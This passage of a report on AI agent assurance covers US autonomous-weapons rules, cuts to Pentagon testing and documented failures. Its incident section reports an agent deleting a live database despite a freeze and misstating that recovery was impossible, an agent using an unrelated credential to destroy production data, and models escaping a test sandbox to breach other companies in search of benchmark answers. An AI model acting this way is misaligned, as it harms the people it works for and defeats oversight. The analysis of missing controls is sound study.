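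A backup agent that runs on the same model will not help if the model is the problem. Staff can take over only if there are enough of them and they still know how to do the work. If a bank's agent handles 2,000 conversations a day and staff can manage 300, a backlog of 1,700 builds up on the first day. The bank could have employees deal with the urgent cases and give everyone else a realistic waiting time. The bank can find out whether this works only by switching the agent off for a few hours in a planned exercise.

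The bank also needs a rule for restarting the agent. ASTM's monitor can return control to the complex controller automatically, and the bank could likewise restart the agent automatically after a brief fault in the payment system. If the agent has tried to pay a stranger, it should stay off until staff have found and corrected the cause and repeated the relevant tests.

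## Testing and review of military AI

Since 2012, the US armed forces have had rules for testing, limiting and switching off autonomous weapons. The latest public version is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers only weapons, so agents that defend networks or draft plans fall under other rules, many of which are harder to enforce.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

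The directive classifies weapons by how their targets are selected, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. Autonomous weapons can select and engage targets by themselves once activated. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

An armed drone is semi-autonomous if an operator sends it to attack a particular column of enemy tanks she has picked out, even if it steers itself, tracks the tanks and chooses when to fire. It is autonomous if she sends it to search a valley for any tank of a certain model, because the department counts a model of tank as a type of target, not a specific group. A drone that can do both counts as autonomous when officials decide whether it needs extra review.

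A weapon can also be autonomous while a person watches it. The department calls such a weapon "operator-supervised" if someone can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. People use the term "autonomous weapon" differently. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon should update its definitions but keep their basic structure.

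### Human judgement without a human in the loop

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that US policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to control them manually, despite frequent claims in news reports. A weapon's design must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but people can exercise that judgement before launch by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

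The tank-hunting drone's commander might decide that the valley contains enemy tanks and no civilians, that the drone can recognise the tanks, and that it may search for two hours. Nobody then has to approve the attack itself. In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within a weapon. This makes the requirement hard to test. A tester can check whether the refund agent from the earlier sections exceeded $50, but two reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether the commander exercised enough judgement over the drone.

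The Pentagon describes its current practice more strictly. In June 2026 an official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The directive would allow the department to change this practice, and military planners are considering doing so. In April they revised the targeting doctrine without announcing it. The revision envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also says that such reliance on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

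If the armed forces move from approval to monitoring, they will depend on people to watch a machine that usually works, which Bainbridge's research suggests people do badly.

### Limits of time and place, and realistic tests

An autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or request further input from the operator. In the valley example, the drone would have to stop hunting when the two hours expired or if it drifted over the next valley. If the enemy had jammed its radio, it could not request input and would have to stop on its own.

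The directive sets no maximum period or area, and no acceptable failure rate. Reducing failures means lowering the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. The department rejects the idea of minimising risk by never attacking anything. The directive has a senior official oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

Tests must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts. For the drone, testers might cover tanks with netting, place decoys in the valley, jam its navigation signals or try to break into its software. They must also look for unexpected behaviour when the parts work together. If the testers never tried decoys, they would learn little about how often the drone would attack one, even from 3,000 clean runs.

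The services have to retest weapons after changes. The directive treats a weapon as having several operating states (the drone might have four), and a "state transition matrix" sets out how the weapon can move between them.

| From | Search | Track | Attack | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Track | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Attack | No | No | – | Yes |
| Return | No | No | No | – |

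The drone in this example has to track a target before attacking it, which gives its software time to confirm what the target is. A software update that let it go straight from searching to attacking would change only one "No" to "Yes", but it would remove a safety step, so the department might require new operational tests of the whole weapon. A change within a single state, such as a better tracking algorithm, might need only tests of that state and of the critical safety features.

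Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram AI weapons with new data, for instance after the enemy paints its tanks differently. Fast reprogramming lets the services correct errors sooner, but every update needs testing. The directive encourages the use of automated tools such as simulations for this testing, although the accuracy of a simulation of the new paint depends on how well engineers know how it will appear to the weapon's sensors.

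### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials at two points, before formal development and before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

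The reviewers first check whether the design and plans will allow enough human judgement, keep the weapon within its limits and account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they look for results from realistic tests, trained operators and a monitoring system that can detect changes in the weapon's data or use. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

Many weapons are exempt from this senior review, though not from testing or legal review.

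| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on an aircraft the pilot selected | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while the crew supervises | No | It defends a crewed ship against equipment |
| A supervised gun that protects an uncrewed vessel from attack drones | No | It defends an uncrewed vehicle against equipment |
| A device that disables vehicles' electronics without destroying them | No | It uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
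| The ship's gun with a new mode for firing at people in small boats | Yes | The exemption covers only equipment as a target |
| The drone that searches a valley for tanks | Yes | It selects targets itself and is not defending anything |

The exemptions for defensive guns make sense because a crew may have only seconds to respond to a missile. The exemptions depend on how the armed forces intend to use a weapon. Commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption or to modify it for such use.

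A weapon that has passed the review must go through it again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change "substantially". The officers who want an upgrade have a reason to consider it minor, a weakness this rule shares with the list of changes that void an Agent Reliability Profile.

The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the testing requirements, which are in a separate part of the directive. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, reproduced in AGORA, requires the defence secretary to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any waiver and give the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The armed forces could therefore use the weapon before Congress learns of the waiver.

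Until the end of 2029, the secretary must also send Congress an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. But senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has or is developing such weapons, so outsiders cannot tell how many the reviewers have examined or rejected.

### Cyber agents and planning tools

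The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and anything else that is not a weapon system. It therefore does not cover Army Cyber Command's agents, even when they help to attack an enemy's network, or the drafting assistants on GenAI.mil.

Planning and targeting software is harder to classify because it can influence an attack without carrying it out. The Pentagon's Maven system detects and identifies objects in images and video and helps military commands locate them, according to *Artificial Intelligence* by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. If Maven labelled a school bus as a missile launcher, and an officer selected it and fired a guided missile, the missile would count as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. The missile could pass every test and hit where the officer aimed. The error would have come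 from Maven, which probably isn't a weapon system under the directive. The officer's approval would protect the people on the bus only if she had the time and information to question the label.

The Pentagon announced more tools of this kind in June 2026. Its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, described a network of AI agents that would give commanders information faster while "keeping human judgment at the center of every targeting decision".

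Non-weapon AI is still subject to the law of war where it applies, to cyber security rules and to the five ethical principles the department adopted in 2020. These principles require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Being governable means, among other things, that people can switch off a system that shows unintended behaviour. In 2021 the department added six tenets for "Responsible AI", and in 2022 it set out 64 lines of work to put them into practice.

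Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review of this work, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Project teams understand that the tenets matter, but the tenets lack the directive's detailed procedure of tests, approvals and waivers.

The Pentagon now has firmer rules for software that AI helps to write. An instruction that took effect in September 2026 treats AI-generated code as unverified, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. Teams must also record the models and versions they used, which will help investigators if a model has introduced the same flaw into several programs. The instruction covers only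 how teams produce software, so an agent built entirely from carefully reviewed code could still give a commander bad advice.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum's main aim is to speed up the use of AI. It also requires AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it does not name any of the directive's safeguards for removal.

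In the memorandum, "controllability" means the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it when necessary. Read strictly, this definition could be more demanding than the present directive. The tank-hunting drone can lawfully lose contact with its operator as long as it stays within its limits, but the operator cannot correct it while contact is lost. The effect on weapons will depend on how the Pentagon turns the definition into rules.

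The 90 days ended on 3 September. No revised directive appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the 2023 version is still the latest available. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a revision without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The defence secretary must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, so they should learn of even an unpublished revision.

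A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine combat veteran, objected to the 90-day timetable in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, doubting that it allowed enough analysis (Gallego, 2026). He argued that an update that weakened the safeguards could lead to attacks on US troops, allied forces or civilians, and that an ally might respond by closing its bases or airspace to US forces. An enemy would then have a reason to cause such an accident, for example by tricking a hastily tested weapon into attacking a village near a US base.

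Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent attacks on US troops, whether the department had assessed the risk of sabotage, and whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory. He requested answers within two weeks. He wrote before anyone had published a new text, so his argument is conditional. An update could also close gaps in the old directive, for instance by extending the senior review to software that recommends targets. But his point about manipulation shows that a rushed revision might put testing against an adaptive enemy at risk. Such tests are slow because testers have to try a deception, see how the weapon responds and then think of a better one.

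The Pentagon is preparing to use many more autonomous systems. On 30 September, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. The command is due to reach its first level of readiness by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its leaders will have to decide early how to fit tests and reviews into that schedule.

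### Cuts at the independent test office

The Pentagon's independent test office, led by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, sets standards for realistic tests, approves test plans for major programmes and evaluates the results. Under the directive, it also decides how much new testing a weapon needs after certain changes, such as a change to the drone's state transition matrix.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end contractor support within seven days. In his memo, he projected savings of $300 million a year and claimed the change would make the armed forces more lethal, ready and efficient. GAO audited the results from January to June 2026, and Military Times reported its findings.

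| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian posts | 126 | 30 ordered, 45 by September 2025 |
| Programmes overseen | 265 in fiscal 2024 | 173 in fiscal 2025 |
| Programmes per civilian post | 2.1 | 3.8 |

The last row is a rough calculation that ignores the contractors, so the workload per person probably rose more than the figures show. Staff told GAO that they now cover more weapons, often outside their fields, and that the office lacks expertise in electronic warfare. That gap matters especially for autonomous weapons, because jamming and false signals can mislead the sensors they use to find targets.

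The office had overseen between 237 and 266 programmes a year since 2021, so the fall to 173 was abrupt. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests, mergers or cancellation. Others left because the office decided they no longer needed oversight. The total does not show how many of the remaining programmes involve AI or autonomous weapons.

The office oversees even fewer of the "middle tier" programmes, which skip some of the usual steps so that troops receive new equipment sooner. In February 2026 its list included 15 of about 110, or roughly 14 per cent. Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to examine more of them. Staff warned that the services could use fast-track programmes to avoid the operational and live-fire tests that the law requires.

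Directive 3000.09 applies to autonomous weapons whichever route they take and whether or not the test office oversees them. A service developing the tank-hunting drone on the fast track would still have to test it. But if the drone is not on the office's list, the service may be the only judge of those tests, and it has usually already told Congress and its commanders when the weapon will arrive.

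GAO concluded that the cuts make weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. It did not report a confirmed case of a weapon entering service with an undetected fault, but that is only mildly reassuring, because a smaller test office finds fewer faults and some faults may appear only in combat.

As part of the cuts, the office closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies, but it also set up new cyber and space units and staffed them faster than most of its other units. The new units could help with the kinds of system the directive leaves out. By May 2026, the office had not delivered the report Congress had requested on how the reorganisation affected testing. GAO made no formal recommendations, but it asked lawmakers to consider putting fast-track programmes explicitly under the office's authority.

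### The department's case for speed

Hegseth acknowledges that faster fielding carries risks. In November 2025 he said at the National War College, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, he would accept more faulty purchases so that fewer troops have to fight without the equipment they need.

If a base has no way to shoot down attack drones, soldiers may die while officials finish testing a device that already works well. In a memo signed in September 2026, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a device (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). Officials who reject a request must give a signed explanation. If tests indicate a low or manageable risk, they must issue an interim or limited approval while they finish the paperwork. Lawyers should complete their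 reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo in November (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

Some of these measures save time without reducing safety. Under the memo, a service may not repeat another service's safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. A second identical review would probably add little evidence. However, a device that has worked in a desert may still need tests before sailors use it on a crowded ship.

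A simple comparison shows when testing costs more lives than it saves. Let *d* be the number of deaths a month that the weapon would prevent, *m* the number of months that testing delays it, *q* the chance that testing finds and corrects a serious fault, and *L* the number of deaths that the fault would have caused. Testing saves lives overall if

q × L > d × m

Suppose a counter-drone gun would prevent two deaths a month, and testing would delay its use by three months. Six people would die whom the gun would have saved. If the gun might have a fault that would kill 40 people, for instance by wrongly identifying a friendly helicopter as a drone, testing is worthwhile only if it has more than a 15 per cent chance of finding the fault. If the department cuts the delay to one month, the threshold falls to 5 per cent.

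The department's argument is therefore sound in some cases, but officials need estimates of *q* and *L* to know which ones. Independent testers are best placed to supply those estimates. Cutting their number may bring weapons into service faster, but it makes it harder to tell when speed is worth the risk. The comparison also leaves out the soldiers and civilians who might die if a new weapon starts or widens a conflict.

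### Ten AI projects

The Pentagon's practice outside the directive is just as hard to judge. The department reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one selected use each and published the results in October 2026. The ten uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

Most of the 10 Pentagon AI project teams that GAO reviewed had taken at least initial steps to follow the six Responsible AI tenets. Four reported that none of their project's requirements were in line with the tenets, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). This means those teams had not turned the tenets into conditions the product must meet. If a contract doesn't require a way to switch an agent off, for example, the supplier has no contractual duty to provide one, and testers have no requirement to test against.

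Three of the ten respondents did not know whether anyone would continue to monitor the AI after it entered service. They may have worked on development and not known the operators' plans. Developers should still know, because a monitor can only check data that the developers have designed the system to record.

Six of the ten teams had identified risks in using their projects in operations. This is not necessarily a bad sign, because every useful military system has risks and a team that finds none may not have looked hard enough. It would be more worrying if the teams had done nothing about the risks they found.

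These answers do not show how common the problems are across the department. GAO selected one project from each organisation, so a service with dozens of projects counted the same as an agency with a few. Some projects were at an early stage, when a team may not yet have planned its monitoring. The respondents also described their own work, and some may have interpreted "aligned" more generously than others.

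The sample is also small. Even if GAO had drawn the ten projects at random, a result of four in ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. The survey is good evidence that such gaps exist in important projects, but it does not show that 40 per cent of military AI lacks suitable requirements.

GAO's findings about the department's central programme do not depend on the sample. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 planned lines of work were incomplete, according to Military Times. The division responsible for them had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. The council where different parts of the department discuss Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four organisations reported problems during that time that more collaboration could have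 eased.

The department agreed to give the council a charter and address the staffing shortage, but had done neither by 22 October, a GAO representative told NPR. Hegseth had already argued in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

### The British approach

In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a single set of mandatory rules for AI in weapons, planning tools and office software. Defence organisations must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life.

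Developers of a British AI agent that recommends targets must follow JSP 936 whether or not the agent counts as part of a weapon. A similar American agent would probably fall outside Directive 3000.09 and depend more on the tenets. The two countries' rules are equally vague about human involvement. The UK calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets, which leaves as much room for disagreement as the American wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment". Broader rules protect people only if teams follow them, as GAO's work on the American tenets shows.

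### When the supplier sets limits

Armed forces that buy a commercial model may also have to accept its developer's limits on its use. A developer can put such limits in the contract, train the model to refuse certain requests or cut off a customer that breaks the terms. These limits can be stricter than the law. For example, US policy permits autonomous weapons, but a developer could forbid the use of its model in them.

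After Anthropic refused to lift its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the government labelled the company a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon left it out of new deals. Anthropic then sued the Trump administration over the label, according to Military Times' *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026). The lawsuit concerns the label, so winning would not necessarily oblige the Pentagon to accept the company's terms.

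The government argues that the military answers to elected leaders and the law, and that troops must be able to depend on their tools. A company that could disable a planning system because it disapproved of an operation might endanger people who had no alternative. The department's January 2026 strategy favours models without usage policies that could restrict lawful military applications. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

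The restriction on unapproved changes helps assurance, whatever one thinks of the rest, because introducing a new model without notice can invalidate the armed forces' test results, just as it can a bank's.

The argument for letting a supplier limit military use of its model is that the model may be unreliable even when the use is lawful. The supplier has usually seen its model fail in more ways than any one customer has, and it may know that nobody has tested the model for choosing targets. Its refusal can also protect people when public rules are vague or the government is rewriting them. But a supplier is not an independent tester, because it may exaggerate its model's dangers to protect its reputation or play them down to win a contract. It may also be unable to see how the military uses the model on a classified network.

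Distinguishing a limit agreed in advance from a company's power to interfere later could settle part of the disagreement. If a contract excludes autonomous weapons from the start, commanders can plan accordingly and buy another model for that purpose, but they cannot plan around a company that might switch off a system during a battle. A technical test of the model cannot settle the harder question of whether a company should be able to exclude a lawful use at all.

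## Documented failures and the controls that were missing

Few failures of AI agents have a public record good enough to show which control was missing and what harm its absence caused. A tribunal ruled on Air Canada's chatbot and a regulator investigated Knight Capital's trading software, but most accounts of agent failures come from the companies involved, which have reasons to blame each other. The cases also differ. Air Canada's chatbot could only answer questions, while the agents in two other cases could delete live data. The Hugging Face breach happened during a test, and neither Knight's software nor the Patriot missile system contained a language model.

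### Wrong answers to customers

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, Moffatt consulted a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight from Vancouver. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. When Moffatt phoned the airline that day, an employee said the fare would be about C$380 each way, but there is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule against claims after travel.

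Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the refund within a week. In February 2023, after months of emails, an employee admitted that the chatbot had given "misleading words" and said Air Canada had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The tribunal held the airline responsible and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

A test comparing the Air Canada chatbot's answers with the airline's policy pages would probably have helped. Limits on the chatbot's actions would not have helped, because it had no power to grant or refuse a refund. The reply may have come from an outdated script rather than a language model, since the conversation took place before ChatGPT was released and Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked.

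In April 2025, customers of Cursor, a programming tool made by Anysphere, found that it logged them out when they switched devices, and some emailed support. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that "Sam", an AI system with a human name, replied that this was expected under a new login policy, but no such policy existed. The error came to light when users discussed the replies on Reddit and the forum Hacker News. Some said there that they were cancelling their subscriptions, though nobody has published how many did.

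A software fault on slow connections caused the logouts, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. Cursor fixed the fault, refunded the developer who raised the issue, and began labelling AI-written support emails. The invented policy had made the fault harder to find, because customers had no reason to complain again if they believed it. The labels warn customers to be sceptical but do not make the answers more accurate.

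Ng and colleagues suggest checking replies about company policy against a source that the company maintains outside the model. Cursor's software could have held back any email that cited a policy missing from the company's documents. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the right page but still contradicted it, so the check has to compare the reply with the source's content.

### A database deleted during a freeze

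In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He described what he wanted in plain language, and the agent wrote and ran the code. On the ninth day the agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

Lemkin had declared a freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and Replit's platform had no way to enforce it. The agent could also reach live data while developing and testing the application, because the test and live versions used the same database, which SaaStr admits it had never imagined.

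When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that restoring an earlier version would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that he tried anyway and got the data back. The agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so its answer was probably a guess. A less persistent user might have accepted the loss. Lemkin said he would have challenged the agent if he had known how unreliable such statements were.

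Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced changes within 72 hours. Replit would separate test databases from live ones automatically, make restoring data easier, give the agent access to the documentation, and add a mode in which the agent could discuss plans but not change anything. The separation is the strongest measure because it works even if the agent ignores its instructions. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode is a true freeze, since the agent can make changes once the user leaves it.

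### A credential that opened too much

PocketOS, a small US company, makes reservation and payment software for car-rental businesses. In April 2026 it was using Cursor's programming agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent ran into a problem with a credential there. Jeremy Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent then found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume contained the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

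PocketOS had created that credential to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. Crane blames Railway, saying it offered no way to restrict the credential. In Railway's version, given in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, narrower credentials existed, but the process for creating a credential did not make the right choice obvious.

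Railway also had a safeguard against accidental deletion, but it covered only the dashboard. Railway waited 48 hours before erasing a volume that a person deleted there, but erased it at once if a program sent the same instruction through an older interface. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so even a one-hour delay would have saved the database. A bank could have the same gap if employees must confirm a large transfer on the payment screen but its agents use an interface that doesn't require confirmation.

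The deletion also made the backups look unavailable, and PocketOS fell back on a copy that was three months old. On Saturday, the rental businesses had no record of customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day reconstructing bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he still didn't know whether Railway could recover the data.

Railway could restore the data because it kept separate copies off site for disasters. Its chief executive said his team restored everything within 30 minutes of his speaking to Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Nearly all the disruption therefore came from the time it took to reach someone who knew about the copies and could use them. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the older interface and to the deletion of backups, and it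 plans to make clearer how much access each credential gives.

Crane published the agent's explanation as a "confession". It listed the safety rules the agent had broken, including one against destructive actions that the user had not requested. Ng and colleagues would class this text as soft evidence. The model wrote it after the deletion, in reply to Crane's question, and it may not describe what led the agent to delete the data. The request that Railway's systems received is much better evidence. But Crane's conclusion does not depend on the confession. He had paid for what he considered the best model available and given it written rules, and he argues that the hosting provider's own systems have to enforce such rules.

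He wants every destructive action to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a reply to a text message. This would have stopped the deletion if Crane had read the message carefully. The experiments on approval suggest that people are less likely to read carefully if they receive dozens of messages a day, so the requirement would work best for a short list of rare and irreversible actions.

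### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Sources told the Hindustan Times in November 2026 that no bank had yet suffered an incident like the one at Hugging Face. They were discussing agents that escape their restrictions. Banks' agents may still have made ordinary but expensive mistakes, such as wrong payments, which a bank can correct without telling anyone.

In the best-documented case of software losing money at high speed, the US brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 after its trading software ran out of control for about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the loss to a fault in the program that sent customers' orders to the market. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

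The program split a large order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when they added up to the original. Knight had used a function called Power Peg for this until 2003, and left the code in place after that. In 2012 it wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A server that still had the old code would start Power Peg whenever it received one of the new orders.

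Knight had several chances to prevent the loss.

| When | What happened | What could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Knight moved the part of the code that counted completed shares, so Power Peg could no longer tell when to stop | Retesting Power Peg after the change |
| Late July 2012 | A technician installed the new code on seven of eight servers | A check by a second technician |
| 1 August, from 8.01 a.m. | The system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled" | Treating the emails as alarms |
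| 1 August, after 9.30 a.m. | The eighth server kept sending orders for purchases and sales that were already complete | Comparing the orders going out with those coming in |
| During the next 45 minutes | Staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg there too | A procedure for disconnecting the program from the market |

The eighth server sent out a huge number of orders in response to some of 212 small customer orders, and the error grew when the other seven servers began doing the same. The 212 orders led to more than 4 million trades, an average of about 19,000 each. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10 per cent, so some other investors paid more or received less than they otherwise would have.

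Knight had a $2 million limit on positions in the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but no software blocked orders once the account exceeded it. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion. At the average rate, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. An automatic block wouldn't have stopped orders already on their way to the market, but it would have prevented almost all of the loss.

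Knight relied on people watching a screen. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but the screen did not display the limits or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, so Knight might have lost around $50 million even if staff had disconnected the program after five minutes.

Knight had also received a warning the previous October, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added a line to a checklist, but did not consider whether other systems could send mistaken orders. Companies that fix only the fault behind an incident risk a similar failure in another system. Railway's 48-hour delay, for example, protects PocketOS's storage there but not its accounts with other suppliers.

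Knight had to pay $12 million in the SEC's first case under a rule on brokers' access to markets (SEC, 2013). It also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it developed software, limited its exposure and responded to incidents.

Engineers could reproduce Knight's fault by running the same code again. An AI agent might behave differently the next time, which makes its faults harder to find. But an enforced limit on positions works the same way whether the orders come from a 2003 program or a language model.

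### A test that escaped into other companies' systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models had reduced safeguards and ran in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. They escaped this environment, compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems, and then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An internal research model did most of this. The agents also reached other organisations' systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

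Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's models were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to ExploitGym, the benchmark they were taking. Neither OpenAI nor a Hugging Face employee who investigated the breach saw any intention to cause damage. OpenAI's models got through other companies' security to look for answers, whereas agents in the Princeton team's GAIA tests had looked up answers on public websites.

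The isolation of the test environment failed, and so did monitoring. The behaviour behind the breach had emerged in May, more than two months earlier, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports, and OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned its models were responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials they had used and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

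OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* argues that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. If that is right, OpenAI already had a suitable monitor but was not using it where the models were most dangerous. A company that relaxes monitoring in a test environment because it is sealed may not find out if the seal fails.

OpenAI considers the breach a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions) as much as of security. A stronger barrier would be enough if the only problem was a weak one, but if the models will also try to get around any barrier between them and a high score, each new barrier has to withstand those attempts. OpenAI's plan addresses security through tighter network access, confined execution, regular security tests and a central incident team, and alignment through changes to training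 and automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July and later asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. Fortune (2026) reported in August that their 91-page analysis covers only 7 to 13 July. It is useful evidence about the attack, but outsiders must rely mainly on OpenAI for what happened in May and June. The full cost to Hugging Face and the other organisations is not public.

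### Patriot missiles and drone boats

Some military failures have received thorough official investigations. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

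The UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were too broad. Engineers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide and had not adapted them to the threat from Iraq. The jet's friendly identification signal had probably failed. The soldiers' training had focused on recognising threats in general rather than on spotting false alarms. Ten days after this incident, a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

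A person approved the shot at the Tornado but had little time and relied on the system's own classification. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust its software. The board recommended giving operators more control. Bainbridge had described the same weakness in factories 20 years earlier.

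More recent accounts of military autonomy are less thorough. In August 2025, Reuters reported two accidents in US Navy drone boat tests that summer. In one, a drone boat stalled off California and another ran into it, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. In the other, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, whose captain was thrown into the sea and rescued. A person familiar with the tests blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and another company's autonomy software.

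According to the same report, the Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with one of the software suppliers. The account relies on unnamed sources and video, so the exact faults are uncertain. If the problem was in how the two companies' software worked together, separate tests of each product could have missed it. The Navy found the problem during testing, as it should, but the second accident shows that testers also need a reliable way to keep a vehicle's engine off while people are close to it.

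### The cases side by side

The table shows the state of each kind of control in these cases, as far as public accounts describe it.

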